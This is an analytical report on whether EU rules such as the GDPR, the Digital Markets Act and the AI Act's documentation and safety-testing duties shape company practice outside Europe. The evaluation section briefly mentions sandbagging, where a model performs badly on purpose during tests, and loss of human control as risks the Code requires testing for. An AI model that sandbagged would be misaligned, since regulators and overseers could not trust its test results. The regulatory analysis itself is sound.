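An 82% probability is only suggestive. The Canadian data for 2013 consisted of 11 requests, all to social media companies, and only one got a helpful answer. More importantly, Canada had had its own right of access since 2001, so companies that answered Canadians better in 2018 were obeying Canadian law better. Mahieu and colleagues attribute the change to enforcement, since the right itself had hardly changed in Europe either. But the fines had, because according to Peukert and colleagues, the GDPR replaced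 national maximums ranging from €12,000 to €600,000 with a maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

This is encouraging for countries that have an AI law but little capacity to enforce it. It is weaker evidence about countries with no AI law, where a company can ignore the request without breaking any rule.

Mahieu and colleagues also explain why different parts of the same law spread differently, and their reasoning resembles Engler's distinction between one-off and recurring costs. Showing a finished privacy policy to more people costs almost nothing. Answering another request for personal data is also cheap if software handles it, which is probably why social media companies offer download tools in countries that do not require them, but every extra request costs money if an employee has to search by hand. Changing what a company does with personal data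 may reduce its revenue for as long as it operates.

### Announcements and what followed them

Microsoft made the clearest promise, saying in May 2018 that it would extend the main GDPR rights, including the rights to see, correct and delete data, to all its consumer customers worldwide. Its answers to access requests that Mahieu and colleagues sent at about the same time differed slightly. The European requester received a log of internet addresses that the Canadian did not. But Google did the reverse, and the researchers attributed such differences to which employee handled the request, so there is no sign that Microsoft was breaking its promise.

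In April 2018, Facebook also advertised new privacy protections for everyone, "no matter where you live". Until about that time, its Irish subsidiary had served most users outside North America. Because the GDPR covers everyone whom a European company serves, a user in Kenya or India could have relied on it. Before the law took effect, Facebook moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion of these users to its American parent. They saw much the same privacy policy as Europeans but lost the European regulator who could enforce it. Frankenreiter notes that some commentators consider avoiding that regulator's enforcement the main reason for the move.

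Even the shared policy did not always lead to shared practice. Facebook had said it would use face recognition only for people who turned it on. According to a later US government complaint, European users did have to turn it on, but it was already on for many American users. The complaint was part of the case that Facebook settled for $5 billion in 2019. The US government penalized Facebook for breaking a promise that American law had never required. A published promise can therefore become binding in a country with no rule on the subject, so some companies will publish less.

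Companies that voluntarily extend EU protections to users elsewhere can also easily withdraw them. In April 2018 Airbnb told American users that they could ask it to erase their data. By January 2019 it offered deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

Other companies treated European users differently from the start. Some American news sites blocked them. The Washington Post sold them a subscription without advertising or outside trackers for $30 a year more than the basic one. *GDPR Freeloaders* (2018), a critique of the law from the think tank ITIF, recommended this approach to other companies.

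### Breach notices

The GDPR's rule on data breaches is probably the closest precedent for the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. A company that discovers a breach must normally report it to a data protection authority within 72 hours. If the breach puts people at high risk, the company must also tell them.

The EU deserves little credit for the notices to users about security breaches that appeared in American policies, although the interview with NYU Law counts them among the GDPR-style terms. The EU borrowed the idea from the United States, where California had required such notices since 2003 and every state had a law on them by mid-2018.

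The GDPR studies looked at trackers and privacy policies, so they can't show whether companies also sent 72-hour reports to authorities that had not asked for them. Companies probably had little reason to, because a company that sends such a report admits a failure, often before it knows what went wrong, to an authority that might then investigate.

Other governments that wanted breach reports passed their own laws. Thailand and South Korea adopted 72-hour deadlines. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives listed companies four business days from when they decide that the incident matters to investors. A large company that suffers a worldwide breach investigates it once but reports it several times, under different deadlines and definitions.

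The practice of investigating breaches probably did spread beyond the EU. To meet a 72-hour deadline, a company needs people who notice breaches quickly and know whom to call, and it would have little reason not to use the same people for a breach in Brazil. Frankenreiter cites a similar suggestion by the legal scholars Meg Leta Jones and Margot Kaminski that companies are more likely to extend their internal compliance routines to other countries than to extend individual rights, though his own method could not test this.

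### Products from a single production line

Physical products provide the strongest examples of companies applying EU rules everywhere. Since July 2006 the EU has restricted lead, mercury, cadmium and several other hazardous substances in electronics. Lead was the hardest to replace because manufacturers used it in the solder that holds components to circuit boards. The usual lead-free solder melts at about 217°C, compared with 183°C for traditional solder, so factories had to adjust their ovens and buy components that could withstand the heat.

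A manufacturer that wanted to keep using lead for American customers would have needed separate components and production processes, and a way to keep them from mixing. One wrong part could make a whole shipment illegal in Europe. Makers of consumer electronics mostly went lead-free everywhere. Lead solder survived mainly in fields such as aerospace and defence, which the EU rules exempted and where manufacturers worried about the reliability of lead-free joints.

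The EU was one of several causes of the shift away from lead. Japanese manufacturers had started removing it before the EU's July 2006 deadline. California tied its own limits for some devices to the EU's from January 2007, and China introduced rules the same year. That left only a few months in which companies selling in California could choose freely whether to follow the EU limits there. But the EU set the date by which factories had to be ready.

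A more recent case is the EU's common charger directive, which required new phones sold from 28 December 2024 to charge through a USB-C port. Apple had opposed the rule for years, but in October 2022 its marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, said the company would have to comply. Apple switched to USB-C worldwide with the iPhone 15 in September 2023.

Apple could have sold iPhones with USB-C in the EU and kept its older connector elsewhere. It already sold American iPhones without the SIM card tray used in most other countries. But a second charging port would have required another set of cables and accessories, just to keep an older connector that many customers did not want. Apple had also moved its laptops and most of its tablets to USB-C, so it might have changed the iPhone eventually without the EU.

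Apple's handling of its older phones is more revealing. When the deadline arrived, it withdrew the iPhone 14 and iPhone SE, which had the old port, from sale in the EU but kept selling them in the United States until February 2025. Apple had already designed and made these phones, so selling them only outside Europe cost it next to nothing. When a new EU requirement takes effect, an AI developer could likewise withdraw its existing models in Europe and keep selling them elsewhere.

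The EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, requires both tests and filings. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards. Larger quantities require more tests. A toxicity study done for Europe is just as valid elsewhere, and the agency publishes much of the information it receives, so regulators and customers in other countries can look it up. But companies do not send the registration itself to countries that have no such requirement.

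A study that a company runs to comply with EU chemicals rules can also trigger a reporting duty in the United States. American law requires chemical companies to inform the Environmental Protection Agency when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a substance presents a substantial risk, whatever the reason for the study. Neither government planned for the two rules to work together. An AI law that required developers to disclose dangerous test results, regardless of why they ran the test, could have the same effect.

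Product-safety law also requires technical documentation similar to the AI Act's. Manufacturers of many products, including electronics covered by the hazardous-substance rules, must compile a technical file that explains how the product meets the requirements. They typically keep it for ten years and show it to the authorities on request. A company that sells the same product everywhere normally has only one file for it, but has no reason to show that file to a government that does not ask. Some governments do ask, and Australia's medical device regulator, for example, accepts European certificates as evidence that a device is safe, so manufacturers can reuse most of the work.

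### Platforms and the Digital Markets Act

Software companies behaved very differently under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022, correctly so far, that much of the law would not strongly affect how companies behaved abroad, because it would cost them less to treat the EU separately than to apply the rules everywhere.

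Apple is the best example of a company limiting its changes to the EU. When its obligations under the Digital Markets Act began in March 2024, it let iPhone users in the EU install apps from rival app stores, and let browser makers there use their own underlying software instead of Apple's. Apple said it had written more than 600 new interfaces for developers to support this. Nearly all of that work would have been just as useful to users in Canada, but Apple didn't enable it there. The phone checks the account's country and the device's location, and someone who leaves the EU for too long can no longer update apps from a rival store.

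So a high engineering cost does not by itself make a company apply one standard everywhere. Apple had to pay for the new interfaces anyway, and limiting them to Europe only required adding a location check. Opening the iPhone everywhere would have put at risk the commissions of up to 30% that Apple charges on many app sales. In 2022, Apple even changed its payment rules for dating apps in the Netherlands alone, after an order from the Dutch competition authority. Rival app stores came to iPhones in Japan in December 2025, when a Japanese law required them.

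Microsoft is an even better comparison because it had extended GDPR rights beyond the EU. Under the DMA, it let Windows users uninstall its Edge browser and turn off web results from its Bing search engine, but only in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Eligibility depends on the region the user selects when setting up the computer. Microsoft's culture had presumably not changed much since 2018, but the DMA's rules helped its competitors, whereas privacy rights were good for its reputation and cost it little advertising revenue. A company's decision to extend one EU law is therefore a poor guide to whether it will extend another.

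### Features that reach Europe late

Companies can also respond to EU law by withholding a product. Meta launched its social network Threads in the United States and Britain in July 2023 and in the EU five months later. In June 2024 Apple said because of the DMA it would hold back three features from the EU that year, including Apple Intelligence, its package of AI tools. These tools reached iPhones in the United States in October 2024 and in the EU around the start of April 2025.

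The companies have an interest in blaming the law, and products often launch in English first. But Apple's explanation is at least partly true. From October 2024, Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac set to American English. The Commission had designated the iPhone's operating system under the DMA but not the Mac's.

Under the GDPR, AI developers have delayed or withheld some products in the EU. Google kept its chatbot Bard out of the EU until July 2023, almost four months after its first release, while it answered questions from the Irish data protection authority. In September 2024, Meta released Llama models that could interpret images, but the licence gave no rights to individuals or companies based in the EU.

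OpenAI made some changes worldwide and others only in Europe after the Italian data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy at the end of March 2023. To restore service a month later, it added an age check for Italian users and a form with which Europeans could object to the use of their data in training. In the same week, it gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. It is unclear whether the Italian order caused this last change, but the pattern fits the other cases. The setting was easy to offer to everyone and went worldwide, while the right to object, which required someone to process requests by hand, stayed in Europe.

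### What the precedents suggest for AI

The table lists what companies did outside the EU, leaving out cases where a local law required the same thing.

| Law | What it regulated | Cost of a separate practice | What companies did outside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Trackers on websites | Low | Cut them slightly, then reversed the cut |
| GDPR | Text of privacy policies | Low | Often used one document |
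| GDPR | Users' rights over their data | Low if limited in the policy | Mostly kept them for Europeans; some large companies extended them |
| GDPR | Breach reports to regulators | Close to zero | No evidence of voluntary reports |
| Hazardous substances | Materials in electronics | High | Mostly made one lead-free product |
| REACH | Hazard tests on chemicals | High if repeated | Could reuse the same results |
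| REACH | Registration files | Close to zero | Filed only where required |
| Common charger | Charging port on phones | High for new models, low for old ones | Apple changed new models everywhere and sold off old ones |
| Digital Markets Act | App stores, browsers, default settings | Low | Mostly kept changes to Europe |

Judging by these precedents, a developer will probably write a single technical file for each model, with European additions, and publish the same general description of the model everywhere. It will be more careful with anything that gives someone a right or a claim against it. The full file will stay with the company and the AI Office until another government asks for it.

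Tests done for the EU should carry over to other countries more easily, as toxicity studies do. A company's response to the results is less certain to carry over. A safeguard trained into the model is present wherever the model is used, like lead-free solder in electronics, but other safeguards can be switched off by country, like rival app stores on the iPhone. The DMA cases suggest that companies will switch off such safeguards outside the EU when keeping them on costs enough money.

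Reports to a regulator are the least likely to spread. Neither the breach rules nor chemical registration offers an example of companies volunteering such reports on any significant scale. The work behind the reports could still spread, particularly if one team handles incidents for the whole company.

I put more weight on the prediction about reports than on the one about tests, because the analogy between AI models and physical products is weaker than it looks. A developer can update a model or its filters overnight, whereas the solder in a phone stays the same after it leaves the factory. Any competent laboratory can also check whether electronics exceed the percentage limit on lead. There is no equally settled way to measure whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so two companies could both claim to run the European test and do quite different things.

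The GDPR evidence may be too pessimistic a guide to frontier AI. It comes mostly from hundreds or thousands of websites, many of which had little reason to think about Europe. Only a handful of companies train frontier models. They are large, politicians watch them closely, and they want to avoid stricter laws at home. Frankenreiter found companies most willing to extend European rights under these conditions. However, his data end in 2019. California's privacy law took effect in January 2020, so an American company that gives its users European-style rights today may be doing so to comply with California law.

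The DMA is an extreme case of a rule that companies had reason to confine to the EU, because it threatens how gatekeepers make money. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities does not threaten a developer's business in the same way, unless the tests delay a launch. Delay could matter more for frontier models than it did for Threads or Apple Intelligence, because a model released five months late may already be out of date.

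## Documentation: what is written and who sees it

Manufacturers usually keep one technical file for each product and show it only to authorities that ask. The AI Act's documentation rules for models mostly work the same way, but they also require every provider to publish a summary of the model's training content.

| Document | Main contents | Who receives it | Can people outside the EU read it? |
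|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file | Design, training, data, computing power, energy use | The AI Office, on request | No |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Abilities, limits, how to connect to it | Those companies | Sometimes, as customers |
| Model Documentation Form | Both of the above in one form | Each recipient gets its own part | Only if the company publishes it |
| Summary of training content | Types and sources of training data | Everyone | Yes |

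### The technical file

Annex XI of the Act lists what belongs in the technical file. The provider describes the model's architecture and size, the main training choices and the reasons for them. It records where the training data came from and how it selected and cleaned the data. It also states how much computing power the training used and gives a known or estimated figure for energy use. For a model in the upper tier, it adds its evaluation methods and results and describes any adversarial testing.

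The AI Office must request the file to see it, and officials who receive it must protect any trade secrets in it. A regulator in Tokyo or a rival developer has no right to see it.

Developers keep much of this information confidential. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, its training compute or how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. The Act now requires OpenAI to document this information for its new models, but only the authorities can demand to see it.

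### Information for companies that build on the model

A company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model needs to know what the model does well and where it fails. Annex XII therefore requires providers to tell such companies which tasks the model is meant for, how to connect to it, how much text it can take in at once and what kinds of data went into it. The annex does not require providers to disclose computing power or energy use to these companies, and providers may withhold trade secrets.

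Much of this is ordinary developer documentation. Companies publish it for customers everywhere because nobody could use the model without it.

For the rest, a company can easily treat Europe separately, and OpenAI seems to do so. Its help page on the AI Act has a form for requesting "relevant EU AI Act model documentation", but lists this under support for EU customers. OpenAI does not say there that it would turn away a Brazilian customer, and a Brazilian company that sells its own product in Europe may well be entitled to the documents. But the page makes no such offer to a company that builds only for Brazil. This is close to Christoph's prediction that everyone would get the same model but Europeans would get fuller documentation.

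### The Model Documentation Form

The Code's Transparency chapter combines the two lists in a single Model Documentation Form, which the European Commission presents as an easy way to record what the Act requires. The form marks which items are for the AI Office, which are for national authorities and which are for companies that build on the model.

Signatories promise to keep the form current and to retain old versions for ten years. They also publish contact details for requests, and normally have 14 days to give a company that builds on the model the part of the form meant for it. The Code encourages them to consider publishing some or all of the form but does not require it.

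Meta and xAI, which have not signed the Transparency chapter, can record the same information in any layout that satisfies the AI Office.

### What a confidential file can change

A confidential technical file cannot set a public norm by itself, because people have to see a practice before they can expect it of others. Even if a developer kept an excellent file, its customers in Brazil would not know what to ask a competing developer for, competitors could not copy the file's format, and a foreign government could not tell how long the file was.

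The EU's documentation rules can still affect other countries in less visible ways. A company that has to report its energy use must measure or estimate it, and the figure covers the training run for a product it sells worldwide. Once the documentation exists, another government can demand a copy, and the company can't plausibly object that it would cost too much to compile. An American court could also order the company to hand it over in a lawsuit.

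A company has little reason to show its technical file to anyone where no law requires disclosure. The AI Office does not publish these files, whereas the European Chemicals Agency publishes much of the data it receives.

### The public summary of training content

Providers must write the training summary using the template the AI Office issued in July 2025. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the aim as a "common minimal baseline" for what companies make public.

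*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the template is a six-page form. The provider first identifies itself and the model and gives the rough quantity of each type of data. It then describes its data sources, including public datasets, licensed material, websites it has crawled (copied automatically), data from its users and synthetic data (generated by AI models). Finally, it describes how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content. The summary is meant to help authors, publishers and others enforce their rights.

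OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), for example, names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It also names OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and gives the approximate period of data collection, 2018 to December 2025. It discloses that the training data included synthetic data from OpenAI's own models, including GPT-5.4.

The quantities are much less informative. The form's highest box for text covers anything over 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and OpenAI ticks it. A company that used ten times as much text as OpenAI would tick the same box. The critique *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, from the European digital-policy group Open Future, objects to these broad ranges and argues that the template leaves too much room for ambiguity.

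The template also asks for the top 10% of website domains that the provider crawled, ranked by amount of content. OpenAI lists only types of site, such as government resources, document-sharing services and community sites. An author in Paris or São Paulo can't tell from this whether OpenAI copied her publisher's website.

xAI had answered the question in nearly the same way three weeks earlier. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) has almost the same types of site in almost the same order, and its description of the languages in the data matches OpenAI's word for word. One company may have copied from the other, or both may have worked from a common draft. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis suspected that privacy practices spread through lawyers who share templates, and something similar may be happening here. If so, what is spreading is a way to fill in the form without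 naming a website.

### From five summaries to eighty

The leading developers ignored the duty to publish training data summaries for months after it took effect in August 2025. Open Future criticised three signatories of the Code for releasing new models without proper summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five, none from a major developer. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, still reported no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

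This changed as the date for fines approached. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July 2026, three months after the model reached the EU market and four days before the Commission could impose fines. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries by 7 August, with about 20 missing. The lab is a research group at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running count, has since reached 80 summaries, with 46 models apparently lacking one.

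The lab's count of missing summaries is preliminary. One summary can cover several related models, and OpenAI says its GPT-5.5 disclosures also apply to later releases in the same model's lifecycle. But the pattern for Anthropic is clear. The lab found summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and the models that followed it, but none for six earlier ones, from Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic seems to have started with the models it was selling when fines became possible and left the older ones for later.

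More Chinese companies have published summaries too. On 7 August the lab could find one only from MiniMax. The lab's current list also includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, none of which has signed the Code. It still does not include Alibaba.

Together, these dates are strong evidence that the EU caused the disclosures. The companies had a legal duty and a template for a year, yet most published only when they could be fined. OpenAI also says on its help page that it publishes the summaries under Article 53. California law requires public summaries of training data too, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out, and this may have made the EU's demand easier to accept. But the California law does not explain why an American company would record the date its model went on sale in the EU.

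### Who can read them

OpenAI, Meta and xAI publish their summaries in English on the open web, so readers outside Europe can open the same files as Europeans. Restricting the summaries to Europe would be pointless, since any European could repost them. This makes public documents harder to split between markets than the app stores and default settings that Apple and Microsoft changed only for Europeans.

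The summaries are harder to find than to open. Under the Act's guidance, a company should provide the summary alongside the model, but the lab had to do a lot of manual searching and found some of the dedicated pages by accident. OpenAI's model documentation doesn't link to its summaries. The links are on its general help page on the AI Act, where a customer outside Europe has little reason to look.

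A summary also gives readers outside the EU fewer ways to act on what they learn. European copyright law lets rights holders forbid text and data mining for commercial purposes, and providers use the template to explain how they respected such reservations. OpenAI says that its crawler, GPTBot, obeys robots.txt, a file website owners use to tell crawlers what to avoid. That helps website owners in every country, but OpenAI announced it in August 2023, before the Act became law, so the summary documents an existing worldwide practice.

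The illegal-content section could have more effect abroad. OpenAI writes that it screens training data to avoid or remove content that is illegal under EU law. It sells the same model in Brazil, so any such filtering would shape the model used there too. But OpenAI's wording closely follows the template, and the company may already have been using the same filters.

### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI are the most useful American cases because neither has signed the Code's Transparency or Copyright chapter, yet both have published summaries. Not signing those chapters did not exempt them, because the template is part of the Act's requirements.

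Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Muse Spark names the company's Irish subsidiary as the provider and answers "No" to the question about signing the Code's copyright commitments. Meta discloses that it trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts. In response to the template's question about which websites it crawled, it refers readers to its page for web developers. It also reports the quantities of images and audio in tokens, although the template's units are number of images and hours of sound.

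AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) gave this summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Most models from Anthropic, which signed the whole Code, received the same grades. xAI's Grok 4.5 got a C for both. The AI Office has not adopted the lab's scoring system, but by this measure signing the Code has made no visible difference among the large developers. The best grades went mostly to smaller or publicly backed projects, such as the French company Pleias and Switzerland's Apertus.

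xAI's disclosure has changed more than its grade suggests. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which assessed the earlier model Grok 3, gave the company a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquires data and found that it had provided no information on this. In the summary for Grok 4.5, xAI confirms that it used public datasets, its own crawler, licensed material, user data and synthetic data. In August 2026 it published an updated summary on the same day that Grok 4.6 went on the EU market.

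### Model cards and system cards

Developers were publishing documents about their models long before the Act. In 2019, researchers at Google proposed the model card, a short document that describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it should not be used. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish longer system cards with major releases. These are available worldwide and also cover safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI published GPT-4's system card in March 2023, nine months before EU negotiators agreed on the rules for models.

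OpenAI stresses this continuity in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), a statement published two days before enforcement began. It says it has for years tested models before release, brought in outside experts and published system cards. It dates its main policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, to 2023. It ties a newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework, most directly to the EU. That document explains how OpenAI's existing practices fit the Code and other emerging legal requirements.

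OpenAI has an interest in showing both that it was responsible early and that it complies now. But its dates are easy to check, and they support the view that the EU did not invent the system card. OpenAI's public statement on compliance does not mention its training summaries, the documents the EU has influenced most, although it had published the one for GPT-5.5 only two days earlier.

It is harder to say whether system cards have improved since August 2025. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* suggests some improvement, since it runs to more than 150 pages even though Meta did not need to satisfy the Code. xAI, by contrast, states that the main purpose of its Grok 4.5 card is to detail the model's capabilities. Neither company's choice is much evidence of the EU's influence, because California now has its own publication duties, and xAI (2025) cites the California law in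 the opening lines of its December 2025 risk framework.

The best systematic measure of public disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers and their colleagues have compiled since 2023. It scores companies on 100 questions about what they reveal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier.

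The fall in scores can't be used to measure the AI Act's effect. The models scored in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), including OpenAI's o3, Claude 4, Llama 4 and Grok 3, all came out before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply. The assessment also made several questions harder and added four companies, among them xAI and DeepSeek, so part of the fall comes from the change in method and sample.

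The index is more useful as a record of what companies did not disclose before the duties applied. They were most secretive about training data, training compute and how people use their models after release. The technical file covers the first two. The EU now makes companies publish a vague summary of their training data. It also gets precise compute figures, which it does not publish. If the next edition scores models released after August 2025, it should show whether the summaries have raised the scores on data while the scores on compute stay low.

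### Companies that cite the Act

Some evidence for a Brussels effect comes from a much larger group of companies, most of which use AI but don't build frontier models. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, used a language model to search the public documents of 2,972 large companies in eleven sectors, from energy to real estate. Researchers instructed the model to record a governance framework only if the company clearly stated that it followed one, and staff checked at least a tenth of the sample.

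Only 13% of the companies reported following any AI governance framework. (One graphic gives 28.7%, but the rest of the report uses 13%.) Of the companies that did, 53% cited the EU AI Act and 12% cited the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. According to the report, nearly half of the companies citing the Act were based outside the EU. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Hajdari's article for Euronews, describes a separate analysis by the Foundation that gives this share as 47% and the sample size as 2,973.

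These percentages represent small numbers of companies. They imply that about 205 companies cited the Act and that roughly 96 of those, or about 3% of the sample, were based outside the EU. About 34 of the non-EU companies (35%) were American, and just over half of those were in information technology.

The Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output used there, so many of the 96 non-EU companies are probably bound by the law they cite. Hajdari explains this scope, but opens the article by claiming that the companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act. The study does not separate companies bound by the Act from those that cite it voluntarily, and only the voluntary ones could show a de facto effect.

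A citation also reveals little about what a company does. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 40% of all the companies reported that their board or a committee oversees AI, but only 2.7% reported keeping a formal register of their AI models. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* uses the Foundation's findings to argue that the effect is still at work, but concedes that mentions in company policies are not the real test of it.

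Privacy policies give some idea of how frontier developers respond to regulation. For *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of the privacy policies of language-model companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, along with 115 related documents, up to August 2025. They found that companies changed their policies mainly in response to product releases and regulatory actions.

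The documents end in the month the AI Act's duties on models began, so they can't show how companies responded to those duties. Tao and colleagues also found that companies sometimes replace the name of a specific law with a broader phrase, so a policy can reflect a law without naming it. Counting citations can therefore understate the Act's influence on frontier developers, who may change their practice without mentioning the Act in their privacy policies. It can also overstate that influence, because a bank or a telecoms company may name the Act in its annual report without training a model.

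### Documentation and the three-part test

OpenAI, Anthropic and others publish system cards for everyone, so the cards are in use outside the EU. But the practice predates the Act, and California now requires some publication as well. The EU may yet be the reason companies keep publishing them under commercial pressure, but there is no good evidence of that so far.

The technical file probably covers the same model that a company sells elsewhere, and the Act requires it from Meta and DeepSeek just as it does from OpenAI. But nobody outside the EU can check it or rely on it. The information for companies that build on the model is even less of a global baseline, at least at OpenAI, whose offer of AI Act documentation is aimed at EU customers.

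The training summary comes closest to meeting all three conditions for a global baseline. Readers everywhere can see it, its timing and format suggest that EU rules prompted it, and Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers have published summaries without signing the Code's Transparency chapter. It is less clear that companies follow the rule outside the EU. The summaries from OpenAI, Meta and xAI all give the date the model went on the EU market, so they show companies obeying EU law, with incidental benefits for people elsewhere. A summary in the EU's format for a model that a company does not offer in Europe would be evidence that the company was applying the rule voluntarily, but no such case has come to light.

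The baseline is also low, since a company can apparently meet it without naming any website it has crawled. But that could change quickly. The AI Office is looking into the summaries, according to press reports cited by AI Accountability Lab. If it makes companies list the domains, authors in São Paulo will be able to read the list as soon as authors in Paris can.

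## Evaluation: tests and safeguards built into the model

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory that finds an unacceptable risk must reduce it before going ahead. Evaluation can therefore change the model, whereas a training summary only describes it. This makes evaluation the most promising of the three duties for people outside Europe, provided they get the same model.

### The steps before and after release

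A chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step cycle that a company completes before putting a model on the EU market and repeats when the risks change materially.

The company starts by identifying risks, and it must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort the beliefs of a whole population. It must also look for other risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, and write scenarios for how each harm could happen.

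Next the company analyses each risk, mainly by testing the model. Testers have to try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a real attacker would. They also have to guard against sandbagging, in which a model performs badly on purpose during a test. They get the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model's refusals reveal little about its abilities. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most tests. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, in words or numbers.

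Independent outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is no riskier than an earlier model that qualifies as safe, or the company has searched properly for qualified evaluators and found none. The first exception will rarely apply to a new flagship model, which will normally score higher than its predecessor.

The third step is to decide whether the risks are acceptable. The company must have defined measurable levels of capability in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached, and it must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. But the Code does not set the acceptable level of risk, so two companies could run the same tests, get the same results and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the Code. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, contrasts the Code in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances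 AI Safety* (2025) with American aviation rules, which allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

If the risks are too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the steps. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter questions and answers, or limit access to vetted customers. It must also protect the weights from theft. At a minimum, the defences should withstand a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

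After release, the company monitors how people use the model and runs lighter tests at points it chose in advance. It also gives some outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. The company must not retaliate against them for what they publish, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The Code does not reserve this access for Europeans, so researchers elsewhere could apply.

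### The Framework and the Model Report

Signatories record all this in two documents. The first, the Safety and Security Framework, covers the whole company. It describes the risk levels, the safeguards planned for each, who is responsible for what, and when the company expects its models to reach the next level. The company sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the Framework's approval. It reassesses the Framework at least once a year and logs the reasons for every change.

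The Model Report explains why the company considers a particular model's risks acceptable. It contains the relevant test results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can see what the model did. It is due by the time of release, although the AI Office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. For its most capable models, a company normally sends an update at least every six months. The public gets only summaries of both documents, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

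| Step | What it changes | Does it reach users outside the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, by staff or outsiders | Nothing by itself | Yes, if they get the same model |
| Deciding whether risks are acceptable | Whether and how the company releases the model | Only if one decision governs every market |
| Removing training data, training refusals | The model | Yes |
| Filters and access limits | The service around the model | Only if the company applies them there |
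| Protecting the weights | The company's security | Yes |
| Framework and Model Report | Nothing by themselves; they are filings | Only through public summaries |

The Code's examples of safeguards include both trained refusals and filters, so a company can choose filters, which it can switch off by country.

Filters are already an important part of developers' safeguards against biological weapons. In October 2024, on the page where it tracks its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) described plans for four layers of protection: access controls, programs that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the safeguards. All four sit outside the model. Anthropic planned to relax them for particular customers after checking their identity and intended use, and did not mention relaxing them by country. It made these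 plans nine months before the Code came out, so the EU is not the reason they exist.

A company could also respond to an unacceptable risk by withholding the model from Europe alone. The Code lists restricting or withdrawing a model as possible measures. But signatories also promise to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable, and a developer would find it awkward to tell the AI Office that a model was too dangerous for Europe while selling it elsewhere. I think this is more realistic for a borderline risk, such as manipulation, than for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

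### What companies were already doing

In April 2025, Lily Stelling and several co-authors published *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, which compared the third draft of the safety chapter with what companies already do. For each measure, they looked for matching passages in the safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

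This is good evidence that the EU did not invent most of what it now requires, but it does not show that the companies already complied. A passage could be relevant even if the company promised much less in it than the draft requires, and the study did not check whether companies kept their promises.

Many of the promises were rather weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

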